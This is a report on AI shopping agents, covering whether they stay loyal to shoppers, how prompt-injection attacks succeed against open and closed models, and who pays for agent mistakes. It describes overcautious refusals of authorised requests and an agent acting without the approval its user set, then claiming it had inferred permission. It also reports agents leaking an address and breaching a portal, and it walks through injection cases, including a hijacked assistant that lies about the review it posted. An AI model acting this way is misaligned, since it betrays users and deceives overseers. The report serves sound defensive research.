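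If a firm runs an honest shopping agent for a million people, sellers will pay to influence what it recommends. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that companies that start out serving users may later build platform agents of their own. Open weights don't prevent this, because the firm still writes the harness, including the model's instructions. The open-weight models that Maier and colleagues tested recommended the sponsored flight almost half the time when their instructions favoured it.

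Open weights make it easier to replace a firm whose shopping agent works for the shopper. Kapoor and colleagues expect large platforms to buy promising rivals or undercut them. If a platform bought a firm whose agent ran on an open-weight model, another firm could build an agent on the same model, and customers who switched would lose little in quality.

A shopper who switches agents might still lose the old agent's memory of tight headbands and past complaints. To address this, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Loyal Agents* project plans to build a working version of the Human Context Protocol, which would connect assistants to a separate program that manages the user's memory. The shopper could then change agents and keep the memory, whether or not either agent used an open-weight model.

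### Does the chance to leave protect shoppers who stay?

Suppose a platform's agent would save a shopper $40 on a purchase, compared with searching alone, if it served the shopper honestly. The platform could take almost $40 through steering, and the shopper would still be better off using the agent. If an advocate that saves $30 becomes available, the platform can take only $10, plus whatever it would cost the shopper to switch. Shoppers could benefit from this limit without using the advocate.

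But the limit holds only if enough shoppers notice what they lose to steering, and few readers in the book experiment noticed any bias. A comparison site or a newspaper could show them the difference by sending the same requests to both agents and publishing the results.

The platform must also be unable to tell who is likely to leave. If it can tell, it may serve those people well and steer everyone else. It has little room to do this with a ranking that is the same for every customer, but a lot with an agent that talks to each shopper privately and remembers years of purchases. Shoppers who never compare prices would then have the least protection.

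Open weights also can't give shoppers an exit by themselves. Kapoor and colleagues use the phrase "a real threat of exit" when they discuss rules to stop platforms from blocking outside agents. An advocate that shops block is no alternative, whatever model it uses. Where shops do let agents in, competing closed assistants offer an exit too. Open weights add competitors that don't need a larger company's permission to keep using their models.

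### Could law or contract make a closed agent loyal?

Lawyers and trustees owe their clients a duty of loyalty, which forbids them from secretly profiting at the client's expense. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) calls for a similar duty for companies that develop or deploy consumer agents, especially in areas such as finance and health. It argues that disclosure isn't enough, because a consumer may never see the options an agent rejected or how it weighed them.

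According to the law review article *Consumer Agents* (2026), American statutes of the 1930s strengthened outside help for workers, through unions, and for investors, through stockbrokers, but not for consumers. Genasci Smith and colleagues note that the Federal Trade Commission's AI cases have mostly concerned exaggerated marketing.

Senator Mark Warner (2026) introduced the AI AGENT Act on July 21 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The bill would require agents to be loyal to their users and would restrict what providers can earn from user data. Providers would register with the Commission, and large platforms would have to give users' chosen agents access. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation*, sees the bill as an attempt to make independent agents a counterweight to the platforms. Genasci Smith and colleagues, however, considered its prospects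 in the Senate uncertain.

Whichever model an agent uses, a legal duty could forbid practices that open weights don't prevent, such as an operator writing a sponsor into the harness, dropping a rival's headphones from the search or accepting a secret commission. The duty that Genasci Smith and colleagues propose would also apply to the company that trained the model. A company that releases open weights could then be answerable for agents it has never seen, which might discourage it from releasing them.

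Companies could also accept such duties by contract, without waiting for Congress. Greenwood (2026), in *Loyal Agent Evals*, reviewed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026 and found that none accepted a duty of loyalty. All four left the user with most of the risk of relying on the output, and paying for a better plan generally didn't change that.

Greenwood points out that a smaller firm can build an agent on one of these models and promise more in its own contract. It could agree to disclose commissions, stay within a spending limit and keep data confidential. Companies that sell software to law firms already accept similar duties, because the law firms could otherwise lose the legal protection for their conversations with clients. Shoppers could hold the smaller firm to its promises, but it would still depend on a closed model that its maker could change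 or withdraw.

Greenwood tested whether a model would keep such promises by giving GPT-4o mini, a small closed model from OpenAI, a contract and a list of what the user had authorised. The model passed 33 of 40 consumer scenarios. Most of the failures were overly cautious refusals of requests the user had authorised.

The test gives little evidence of whether the model stays loyal to the shopper when a seller is paying. Only two of the 40 scenarios involved a payment from a seller, such as a 3% commission on Samsung televisions, and the model passed both. The model had also just been instructed to be loyal, and a company that wanted to steer its customers would write different instructions. Instructions to be loyal don't always work either, since Wu and colleagues found that telling GPT-5.1 to serve only the customer made it recommend sponsored flights more often.

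Someone has to check whether companies comply with laws and contracts. An outside auditor can send test requests to a closed agent, but only an auditor with access to the company's records can see the standing instructions, the commissions and the listings that the search left out. If the operator also used an open-weight model and kept good logs, the auditor could run the same model on the same inputs and see whether it still chose the $139 headphones. With a closed model, this would work only as long as the maker kept the old version available.

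A closed agent could be loyal to the shopper if the company running it accepted a duty of loyalty and someone could inspect the company's records. Open weights are more useful as insurance against a company that refuses that duty, or accepts it and later changes its mind.

### What Consumer Reports and Stanford have built

Consumer Reports, a non-profit that tests products for its members, works with Stanford on the Loyal Agents project. It treats loyalty as a property of the agent together with the organisation that runs it. Its *Engineering "Loyalty By Design" In Agentic Systems* lists five things to get right, which do not include open weights: governance, data handling, the agent's instructions and tools, communication with other agents, and identity and payments.

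Consumer Reports' most widely used product is AskCR, which answers questions using the organisation's own tests and articles. AskCR launched in June 2024 and took 16 months to reach a million questions, then seven more to reach two million, according to *Two Million Questions in AskCR*. This use shows that people will use an adviser that doesn't depend on sellers, but AskCR mostly covers products that Consumer Reports or its partners have examined, and it doesn't buy anything.

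The purchasing agents are still demonstrations that the public can't use. In one from Consumer Reports' *Enhancing Trust in Agentic Commerce*, AskCR recommends a steel pan, and the shopper taps "Buy It For Me" to order it with a Visa card. In another, a shop's kitchen agent pays a small fee to show Consumer Reports' ratings for the blenders a customer is considering. A third prototype, in *Prototyping Consumer‑Authorized Agents*, turns a remark such as a complaint about packaging into a message that a company's support system can process. Consumer Reports started with feedback because it was relatively simple, and it ranks purchases and returns among the hardest tasks.

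Stanford plans a neutral rating service that would test agents for loyalty, and Consumer Reports has discussed a certification mark with the GliaNet Alliance. Participants at their workshop, described in Consumer Reports' *A Trust Governance Layer for AI Agents*, had not settled whether a loyal agent must advance the user's interests or only avoid harming them, or who should certify it.

The project has not relied on open weights so far. Shortly before AskCR's launch, Consumer Reports' *A Responsible Approach to Generative AI Development* described a system that used an OpenAI service to filter questions. It listed the closed models GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus and the open-weight model Llama 3 as possible upgrades. The descriptions of the later shopping demonstrations don't name a model. Greenwood ran the Stanford evaluation on GPT-4o mini because the project had no prototype ready to test.

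Consumer Reports has not accepted a legal duty of loyalty in its general terms either. Greenwood cites its user agreement as an explicit disclaimer because it says that using the service creates no fiduciary relationship. For now, AskCR's users rely mainly on the organisation's non-profit status and reputation.

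## Are closed agents harder to trick?

Even an agent that works only for the shopper can follow a stranger's instructions. Suppose someone reviewing the $139 headphones starts normally, then asks any AI assistant reading the page to call this pair the most comfortable on the site. A person would ignore the request, but an agent might comply because its model receives the review and the shopper's instructions as one long text and has to work out which parts are instructions and which are information.

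The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US standards agency NIST, also calls prompt injection "agent hijacking". CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from January 2025, describes it as the latest form of an old weakness in computer systems that don't keep trusted instructions separate from outside data.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a more harmful case. A customer asks a shopping assistant to post a five-star review. The assistant first reads the existing reviews, one of which is disguised as a notice of a new platform policy. It then posts a one-star review and tells the customer that it posted the five-star one.

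A tricked agent can do more damage when it has more access. One that only compares headphones can give bad advice, but one with a payment method, a delivery address and logins could buy from the wrong seller or pass on personal details. A shopper who has to approve each purchase might notice a wrong item or total on the approval screen, but the screen wouldn't show that the agent had leaked their address.

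### Protection inside the model and around it

*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes defences in the model from defences in the system around it. A maker can train a model to treat text from web pages and emails as information and to ignore any instructions in it. This protection is part of the weights, so anyone who downloads the model gets it.

The rest of the defence is separate software and the people who maintain it. A filter can look for planted instructions before the model reads a page, and another program can check each action before the agent carries it out. An operator can also block the agent from visiting listed sites, watch for unusual behaviour and update these defences when a new attack appears.

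The company behind a closed agent usually supplies both the protections trained into the model and those added around it. Muse, for example, has the Sentinel, which people who download Muse Spark Open don't get. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home gets only the trained-in protections and must assemble the rest. A firm that hosts agents for many shoppers could do this for them, and unlike a household, it could use what it learns from an attack on one customer to protect the others.

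### A public competition to hijack agents

Dziemian and colleagues report on a competition at Gray Swan, a security firm, that mainly tested the protection inside the model. Over three weeks, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models in 41 scenarios, for a share of $40,000 in prizes. The scenarios involved agents that use tools, such as shopping assistants, agents that write code, and agents that operate a computer screen.

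Participants could write only one part of what the agent read, such as a review or an email. But they saw the conversation up to that point and knew which action they had to trigger. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user in its final answer.

Participants tricked the models 8,648 times, in about 3% of attempts, and tricked every model at least once. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, both of which are closed. It was 4.8% against Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. DeepSeek V3.1, also open-weight, was tricked at least once in every scenario it faced, while Claude Opus 4.5 was tricked in 13 of 37.

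Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two more. The table gives the results for some of these models.

| Model | Weights | Attacks that worked in the rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | 2.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 16% |
| Kimi K2, reasoning before it answers | Open | 30% |
| Kimi K2, answering directly | Open | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 45% |
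| Amazon Nova 1 Premier | Closed | 51% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | Open | 53% |

These rates are much higher because every attack in the set had already worked at least once. The set also exaggerates the differences somewhat, since 276 of the attacks had first worked on Qwen3 VL and only 44 on Claude Opus 4.5. Still, open-weight models were generally easier to hijack than the Claude and GPT models in both rounds, but some closed models were no harder to hijack than the open ones.

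A model's general ability did not reliably predict how well it resisted hijacking. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on a test of graduate-level science questions, but participants hijacked Gemini almost twice as often. Across all the models, those with higher scores were hijacked slightly less often, but the correlation of −0.31 could easily have arisen by chance. Dziemian and colleagues think that how a company trains its models matters more.

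The organisers had asked companies to switch off their additional filters, so Claude's lead came mostly from its training. Claude would have kept that lead if Anthropic had released its weights. Releasing weights doesn't prevent a company from training a model equally well, but the makers of the open-weight models in this competition hadn't done so.

Attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model, also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model, whereas none of the attacks that beat Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. One attack text, with small changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A shopper with a weaker model is therefore exposed to simple tricks as well as to attacks developed against a stronger one.

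Real attackers would usually know less about the agent's task than the participants did, so the rates probably overstate the risk from a single attempt. Anthropic had proposed the competition, and its models performed best, but participants saw the models only under random names. All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier. Dziemian (2026) writes in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that Gray Swan plans new rounds every quarter, and warns that even a 0.5% rate is a serious risk for agents that process thousands of outside texts a day.

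### Have open-weight models caught up since?

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 30, 2025, covers R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents based on US frontier models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

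The evaluation compared models by country, not by whether their weights were open. Its four US models were GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Opus 4 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. The announcement also had a political purpose, since it quotes the Secretary of Commerce as saying the report shows "American AI dominates". The result is strong evidence against using those DeepSeek models in a shopping agent, but weaker evidence about open weights in general.

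GLM-5.2, a newer Chinese model that was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June, did much better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 8, 2026) describes tests in which agents worked with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. For each model and task, the testers chose the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks. None of the chosen attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

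CAISI then used an automated system to develop new attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed US models. This second test covered only one malicious task. The closed models also ran with their makers' additional safeguards, while the open-weight models ran without any. That is realistic for a household that simply downloads a model, but a firm that added its own filters to GLM-5.2 might do better.

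Closed models have improved as well. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, withstood attacks in all 129 of the company's browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. On a Gray Swan benchmark, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic later described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on an external benchmark of this kind. However, Anthropic ran the browser test on its own software, and OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

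Such figures depend heavily on the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single very strong attack succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time. Attackers succeeded 33.6% of the time with ten attempts and 63% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 99% of the time, so the model must have resisted some attacks much more reliably than others. A dishonest seller with thousands of listings could try many versions.

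### Practising on a downloaded copy

A seller who wants to hijack a closed agent has to test attacks on the provider's own service. The provider may notice and change the model or its filters. If the agent uses an open-weight model, the seller can download the same model and test attacks in private.

Access to the weights also lets attackers search more systematically for text that makes a model more likely to follow a planted instruction. Chen and colleagues tested an attack that uses the model's internal calculations to guide this search. In a simple text task, the attack succeeded 98.1% of the time against Llama 3.3 70B, a downloadable model from Meta, and 47.1% of the time after they had trained the model to resist prompt injection.

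A user's copy of an open-weight model doesn't change, so the results of a swap test stay valid, but an attack that works on the model will also keep working until the user installs a better model or a filter that stops it. The maker of a closed model can fix the problem for every customer at once.

Closed weights don't prevent attackers from adapting. In experiments that CAISI described in 2025, the best existing attack hijacked an agent based on the closed model Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 11% of cases. After testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed attacks specifically for that model, the best one succeeded in 81%. The new attacks also worked in settings the testers hadn't designed them for.

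### OpenClaw's security record

OpenClaw is an agent that people can run on their own machines with a model of their choice. It can read files, browse the web, send messages and use a wallet, so its security record gives some idea of what could happen if shoppers ran their own agents.

In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) installed OpenClaw on a rented server and connected it to real test accounts for email and chat and to a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. They then tried 169 attacks with aims such as stealing information, running unsafe code or transferring money. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total* lists the overall success rate for each model. The last column of the table leaves out the 15 attacks made through a group chat, because they all succeeded whichever model OpenClaw used.

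| Model used in OpenClaw | Weights | Success rate, all 169 attacks | Success rate without group chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 10.7% | 1.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | 16.6% | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Closed | 27.2% | 20.1% |
| GLM-5 | Open | 27.8% | 20.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 29.6% | 22.7% |

Group chats accounted for 15 of the 18 successful attacks on the Claude-based agent. The agent trusted messages from unverified chat members, and a harness can make this worse by formatting these messages like the user's instructions. Changing the model made no difference to this weakness, but someone who controls the harness can correct it once they know about it.

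Other tests rank the models differently. *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (2026) tested whether OpenClaw blocked malicious commands. OpenClaw stopped 83.0% of attacks when it ran on Claude Opus 4.6, 48.9% on GPT-5.3-Codex, 27.7% on Kimi K2.5 and 17% on DeepSeek V3.2. Kimi had done better than Codex in the tests by Zhao and colleagues. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) also found that Kimi K2.5 was the weaker model in more categories of attack than GPT-5.4 mini was.

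Claude was the most resistant model in both tests that included it, and a shopper can use it in OpenClaw, a harness that the shopper controls. But the shopper would then depend on Anthropic in the way that Kapoor and colleagues warn about.

Users can also add protection to OpenClaw. Zhao and colleagues combined a filter for incoming text with a program that checks each action and allows it, blocks it or asks a person. With GPT-5.3-Codex, this stopped every attack in their test that would otherwise have achieved its goal, and interrupted only 1% of 899 actions in ordinary work. However, they designed the defence for these particular attacks and warn against treating it as general protection.

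People who assemble their own agent also risk installing harmful add-ons from strangers. The evaluation of *ClawGuard* (2026), a similar protective layer, includes malicious or suspicious agent extensions, called "skills", from public collections. Zhao and colleagues also cite work showing that OpenClaw's background activity can silently corrupt its memory. If this happened to a shopping agent, one bad page could influence purchases long after the shopper left it.

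Closed products have had similar flaws. Days after Anthropic launched its agent Claude Cowork, researchers at the security firm PromptArmor found a way to use hidden instructions to steal users' confidential files, VentureBeat reported. Dziemian and colleagues cite earlier attacks that the researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated against OpenAI's browser agent Operator and ChatGPT's long-term memory.

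These cases don't show which kind of agent exposes its users to more harm. Researchers can install OpenClaw and examine every part of it, while much of a closed agent is hidden from them, so the number of published flaws is a poor measure of that risk. The tests measure how often an attack succeeds once an agent encounters it, but not how often shoppers' agents encounter one.

### Can anyone harden an open-weight model?

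Supporters of open weights can reply that a weakly protected model can be hardened. Chen and colleagues at Meta and the University of California, Berkeley, published a training method called Meta-SecAlign, along with two hardened models that others can download and use commercially.

The method starts with an ordinary request and some data, such as a request for a recipe and the word "omelette". The researchers add an unrelated question to the data, such as one about the origins of yoga. Before training, the model answers the request and the added question separately. Training then makes the recipe more likely and the yoga answer less likely, relative to the probabilities the original model gave them. This comparison also discourages unnecessary changes to the model's behaviour.

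An earlier version, SecAlign, always put the planted question at the end of the data, so models learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, even when it came from the user. Chen and colleagues fixed this by moving about half of the planted questions to the beginning. On AgentDojo, a test of agents that use tools, this change raised the share of ordinary tasks that a hardened Llama 3.3 70B completed from 15.5% to 84.5%.

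The training method made some open-weight models nearly as resistant to AgentDojo's ready-made attacks as some closed ones. Attacks on Llama 3.3 70B succeeded 14.7% of the time before the training and 1.9% afterwards. For the newer Qwen3.6-27B, the rate fell from 26.7% to 2.2%, while its completion rate on ordinary tasks fell only from 89.7% to 87.6%. On the same test, attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro and 0.2% against GPT-5.

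People who could adapt their attacks had more success. Meta's hardened Llama, SecAlign-70B, was one of the 13 models in the Gray Swan competition. Dziemian and colleagues collected up to nine successful attacks for each model and scenario. They got 217 against SecAlign-70B and 44 against Claude Opus 4.5, even though SecAlign-70B was tested in fewer scenarios. Chen and colleagues say their models remain vulnerable to strong attacks of this kind.

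Newer training methods may help. Chen's *Qwen3.6-27B-Instruct-SecPO* describes a downloadable model against which one strong adaptive attack succeeded only 5.0% of the time. That is promising for open-weight models, but attackers have had less time to work on this model than on the well-known closed agents.

The hardened models also need a suitable harness. Meta-SecAlign trains a model to ignore instructions in text that the harness has labelled as outside data. If the harness presents a stranger's message as the user's own, as can happen in a group chat, the training offers no protection. A firm that adopts one of these models therefore has to make sure the harness correctly labels every review, web page and email.

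Hardening an agent against tricks can also make it less useful. "Order one size up" in a review is an instruction, but it is also something a shopper would want to know. The University of Illinois' *The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense* tested 48 combinations of models, defences and settings on tasks such as translating text or extracting information from it. It measured how often a model did not follow instructions in the text, and how often it kept the content the task needed. No combination, open or closed, scored high on both.

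The University of Illinois' *SecFid* reports that SecAlign raised the share of cases in which Llama 3.3 70B avoided carrying out injected instructions from 47.8% to 99.3%, but lowered the share in which it kept the necessary content from 96.5% to 71.0%. In a related test, Chen and colleagues asked the models to rephrase commands without obeying them. Llama with SecAlign did so correctly 78.9% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the original. The effect on shopping advice probably depends on the task, so a firm would need to check that its agent still reports useful advice from reviews.

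Few households will do any of this themselves. A firm building an agent advocate could start from the published models and training code, add its own filters and test the result against new attacks. But it would have to repeat much of that work whenever it moved to a newer model, while a firm using Claude gets Anthropic's training against prompt injection with every new version.

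## Who prevents or repairs a bad purchase?

An agent can also buy the wrong thing without anyone tricking it. Suppose the headphone buyer later wants a better pair and asks for wireless headphones for up to $450. The agent finds a suitable model but mistakenly orders the wired version for $400. Supporters of closed platforms can argue that a company can limit what the agent does, notice its errors and take responsibility for the losses. Someone who runs an agent at home has to arrange these protections alone.

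### One $400 order, two agents

With ChatGPT's wallet, the shopper can catch the mistake on the approval screen. But the total is within budget and the two versions have almost the same name, so the shopper approves the order with a fingerprint, and the shop sends the wired headphones.

The shopper then has to ask the shop, which decides on returns, to take the headphones back. If the shop refuses, the shopper can ask the bank that issued the card to reverse the payment (a chargeback). OpenAI says that the wallet preserves a card's existing protections for eligible disputes, such as those over defective items. But these headphones work and are the ones the shopper approved, so this dispute may not qualify.

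Suppose the shopper runs an open-weight model at home in a harness like OpenClaw, with an ordinary card saved in the browser. Whether the shopper sees the order before the agent places it depends on how they set up the harness. If the wrong headphones arrive, the shopper must again go to the shop and then to the bank. But there is no provider to complain to, and the only record of the shopper's instructions is a file on their computer. A bank might give that file little weight, because the shopper could have edited it.

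| Stage | ChatGPT with its wallet | Agent run at home |
|---|---|---|
| Spending limit | Planned | Whatever the shopper sets in the harness or on the card |
| Approval | Required for every purchase | Only if the harness asks |
| Payment | Token in place of the card number | The card itself, unless the shopper gets a virtual one |
| Record | What the shopper authorised | The harness's log, if it keeps one |
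| Return | The shop decides | The shop decides |
| Disputed payment | The card issuer investigates | The card issuer investigates |

### Which safeguards need a closed model?

A shopper can set a spending limit in the model's instructions, in the harness or on the card. An instruction is the weakest of these because the model may misread it or fail to follow it. A few lines of code in the harness can block any order above $450, and a virtual card with a $450 cap would decline the charge even if the harness failed. A $450 limit in any of these places would not have stopped the $400 order. OpenAI plans to add spending limits to its wallet but has given no date, according to *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026), a guide from Chargeflow, a company that helps shops handle chargebacks.

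The harness could have stopped the bad purchase with a confirmation prompt that listed the shopper's requirements next to the product's features, so that "wireless" and "wired" appeared on the same line. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's briefing, recommends extra confirmation for unusual shops, amounts and payment methods, and a warning when a shop's terms are unfavourable. As an example of an error that limits would miss, it describes a flight booking that follows every instruction but leaves one hour between flights to clear customs and recheck bags.

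Logs help to establish who made a mistake, though they can't prevent it. When a buyer asks for wireless headphones and receives wired ones, the shop is at fault if its page described them as wireless. If the page said "wired", the agent misread it or ignored the request.

A payment token or virtual card that works for only one purchase limits further damage. For example, a dishonest shop couldn't charge Muse's single-use card for a second order, but the card would still have paid for the wrong headphones.

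None of these safeguards requires a closed model. Any harness can set limits, ask for confirmation and keep logs. Card networks and wallet companies issue the payment tokens, and may refuse agents they don't recognise.

A household can't easily match a company's ability to learn from many customers. If fifty people returned the same wired headphones in a week, the company could work out that the listing had confused its agent and correct the harness for everyone. A firm that hosts an open-weight model could also have the customers and staff needed to do this. However, Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, warns that monitoring may not work well for AI agents because their decisions are hard to interpret and they act at great speed and scale.

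### Constant questions or hidden approvals

Closed agents don't always use these safeguards well. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compares 21 research designs from 2024 to 2026 with five closed commercial agents. For each design, the paper examines how users state what the agent may do and how the system turns this into rules and enforces them.

They couldn't inspect the commercial agents' internal rules, so they tested the agents as users. They set up new accounts, gave the agents access to an email account or a folder where possible, and tried each permission setting. They then withdrew access and checked whether the agents still had it.

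| Agent | When it asked for permission | What the user couldn't control |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Before every action that a permission covered | No way to approve actions in advance |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | Never, in its remote browser | No permission settings for that browser |
| Claude chatbot | Usually, but an AI reviewer sometimes approved the action instead | No way to turn off the reviewer without blocking the tool |
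| Claude Cowork | Before gaining access to a folder or deleting files | No way within the app to withdraw access from an old session |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | By default, with an optional AI reviewer | No way to use the reviewer for some tools only |

Claude's hidden reviewer can make an approval setting misleading. Michael and Roesner chose "Needs approval" for email drafts, but Claude created one without asking. When they asked why, it said it had inferred permission from their request. They reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic on July 2. An unwanted draft does little harm, but a shopper who chose the same setting for purchases might wrongly expect to see every order before it is placed.

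Michael and Roesner conclude that commercial agents tend either to ask for approval constantly or to leave decisions to an AI reviewer that users can barely see or control. The prompts create an "appearance" of control even where users have limited control. People who see too many prompts also tend to ignore warnings or grant too much access. Someone who has already approved nine harmless actions that day might not notice the word "wired" in the tenth.

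The research designs suggest how a harness could do better. Twelve reduce the user's work, for example by accepting rules in plain language. Eleven express rules in a precise formal language, and twelve enforce rules through ordinary code or the user's decisions, which is more predictable than asking another AI. No design does all three. A design that did could take the instruction "ask me before buying anything I can't return", turn it into a fixed rule and check every order against it.

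A shopper or small firm could build such a system around an open-weight model. However, only six of the 21 designs clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, while most of the commercial agents did. The study doesn't show that agents run at home are safer in practice, since Michael and Roesner tested products from only two companies and no open-source agent. They ran the tests in May and June, before ChatGPT had its wallet, and none of the tasks they describe was a purchase.

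Closed providers' agents have also caused trouble outside such tests. Michael and Roesner cite September 2026 reports that OpenAI's agents breached an Australian portal during routine data collection, and that Muse gave out a user's home address without permission and sent a buyer to his house.

### Who pays in the United States?

In the US, an agent's purchase generally binds its user. Consumer Reports' *Empowering Consumers with Personal AI Agents* traces this to the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted. The Act also lets consumers reverse some purchases when a shop fails to follow a security procedure it had agreed with them. If the shop had agreed to a $300 limit for the agent but didn't apply it, the shopper could have grounds to reverse the $400 order. Without such an agreement, the shopper depends on the shop's return policy or the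 rules for card payments.

Those rules depend on the type of card and whether the shopper authorised the payment. Chargeflow and Goodwin describe the federal limits, which would apply to the $400 order as follows.

| How the bank treats the order | Most the shopper could lose with a debit card | Most the shopper could lose with a credit card |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised | $50 if the shopper reports it within two business days, otherwise up to $400 | $50 |
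| Authorised | $400 | $400, unless the shopper wins a dispute over the goods |

A shopper who approved the order with a fingerprint plainly authorised it. The law is less clear when an agent pays without asking, as an agent run at home might. Under Goodwin's reading of Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers from bank accounts, a debit card payment is authorised if the consumer gave the agent the card details, even if the agent exceeded its instructions.

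Other readings are less certain. Chargeflow describes the official interpretation as concerning a person, such as a relative or co-worker, who borrows a card and spends more than the owner allowed. It found no rule or guidance from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the responsible regulator, on whether software counts as such a person. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) warns that consumers "may be liable for mistakes their agents make", while Lande's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) warns that purchases by AI could greatly increase what banks owe.

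Credit cards give shoppers a better chance of getting their money back. A cardholder can dispute even an authorised payment if they did not accept the goods or the shop did not deliver them as agreed. The shopper could argue that they never accepted wired headphones, and the shop would reply that it sent what the agent ordered. If the shopper won, Goodwin expects that the shop would bear the loss in practice. The company behind the agent would usually pay nothing through this process.

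According to the Consumer Bankers Association, the major card networks voluntarily go further than the law requires by freeing cardholders from liability for unauthorised payments and giving them additional chargeback rights. But Visa's rules of October 24, 2026, as Chargeflow summarises them, hold cardholders responsible for anything done by a company that makes payments through agents. Visa requires these companies to keep order confirmations available for at least 120 days but provides no special dispute procedure for agents' mistakes. TinyFish, a technology company's newsletter, points out that such records show what an agent processed but not its reasoning.

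Shoppers could lose even these protections if an agent paid another way. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that agents looking for lower prices may use newer payment systems, including stablecoins (digital currencies designed to keep a steady value). These systems may offer weaker protection than cards. Someone who gives OpenClaw a cryptocurrency wallet might have no bank to ask for a refund.

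### Who pays in Europe and Britain?

A shopper in the European Union could probably return the headphones without proving who made the mistake. *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, describes the right of withdrawal, which lets consumers cancel a purchase within 14 days without giving a reason. This right protects people who run their own agents as well as those who use a platform's.

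The law offers less help when a purchase can't easily be undone. CERRE's *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, by the law professor Christoph Busch, finds that existing EU rules say little about how the consumer, the agent's provider and the seller should share the loss. EU law also requires a consumer's explicit consent to pay, and it is unsettled whether an agent can give that consent. Busch argues that until the law settles liability, consumers have little reason to trust agents and companies have little incentive to offer them.

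On November 11, the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which would replace the EU's main law on unfair commercial practices and add rules for digital services. According to Chargeflow, Article 26 would require companies that offer buying agents to let consumers choose whether to confirm every purchase, only some purchases or none. Consumers could change their choice at any time and would keep their usual rights even if the agent bought without asking. A provider that earned money from proposing a purchase, or had another conflict of interest, would have to disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation, whichever option the consumer had chosen.

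These rules would make hidden approvals harder to defend. But a shopper who ran an agent at home would have no provider obliged to offer them the choice of settings. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions on the proposal, and that the rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover in some cross-border cases.

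In the UK, a payment is authorised if the customer agreed to it in the way they had arranged with their payment provider. Chargeflow reports that providers usually bear the loss on unauthorised payments, unless the customer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. It is not yet settled whether the customer's consent covers an agent's mistake. The Treasury consulted on changing the rules for agents until October 6 and had not published a response by mid-November.

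British guidance is clearer about agents that businesses use with their customers. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) states in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* that a business is responsible for its agent as it would be for an employee, even if another company supplied the agent. A business that breaks consumer law could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and might have to compensate customers. RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* notes that the guidance itself isn't legally binding.

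A shop would be responsible if its own assistant described the wired headphones as wireless, but the shopper would have no such business to hold responsible if an agent they ran at home misread a correct listing.

### What do the providers promise?

A shopper could still try to recover the $400 from the company behind the agent. Goodwin considers this the least settled kind of dispute in the US. A court would have to decide each case on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. Following the card networks' rules would not protect a provider from a customer's claim that the agent exceeded its authority.

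The provider's terms would affect who bears the loss from a bad purchase, and the four sets of consumer terms that Greenwood reviewed left most of the risk with the user. The main promises in OpenAI's wallet announcement concern payment security and would not make OpenAI pay for a badly chosen product.

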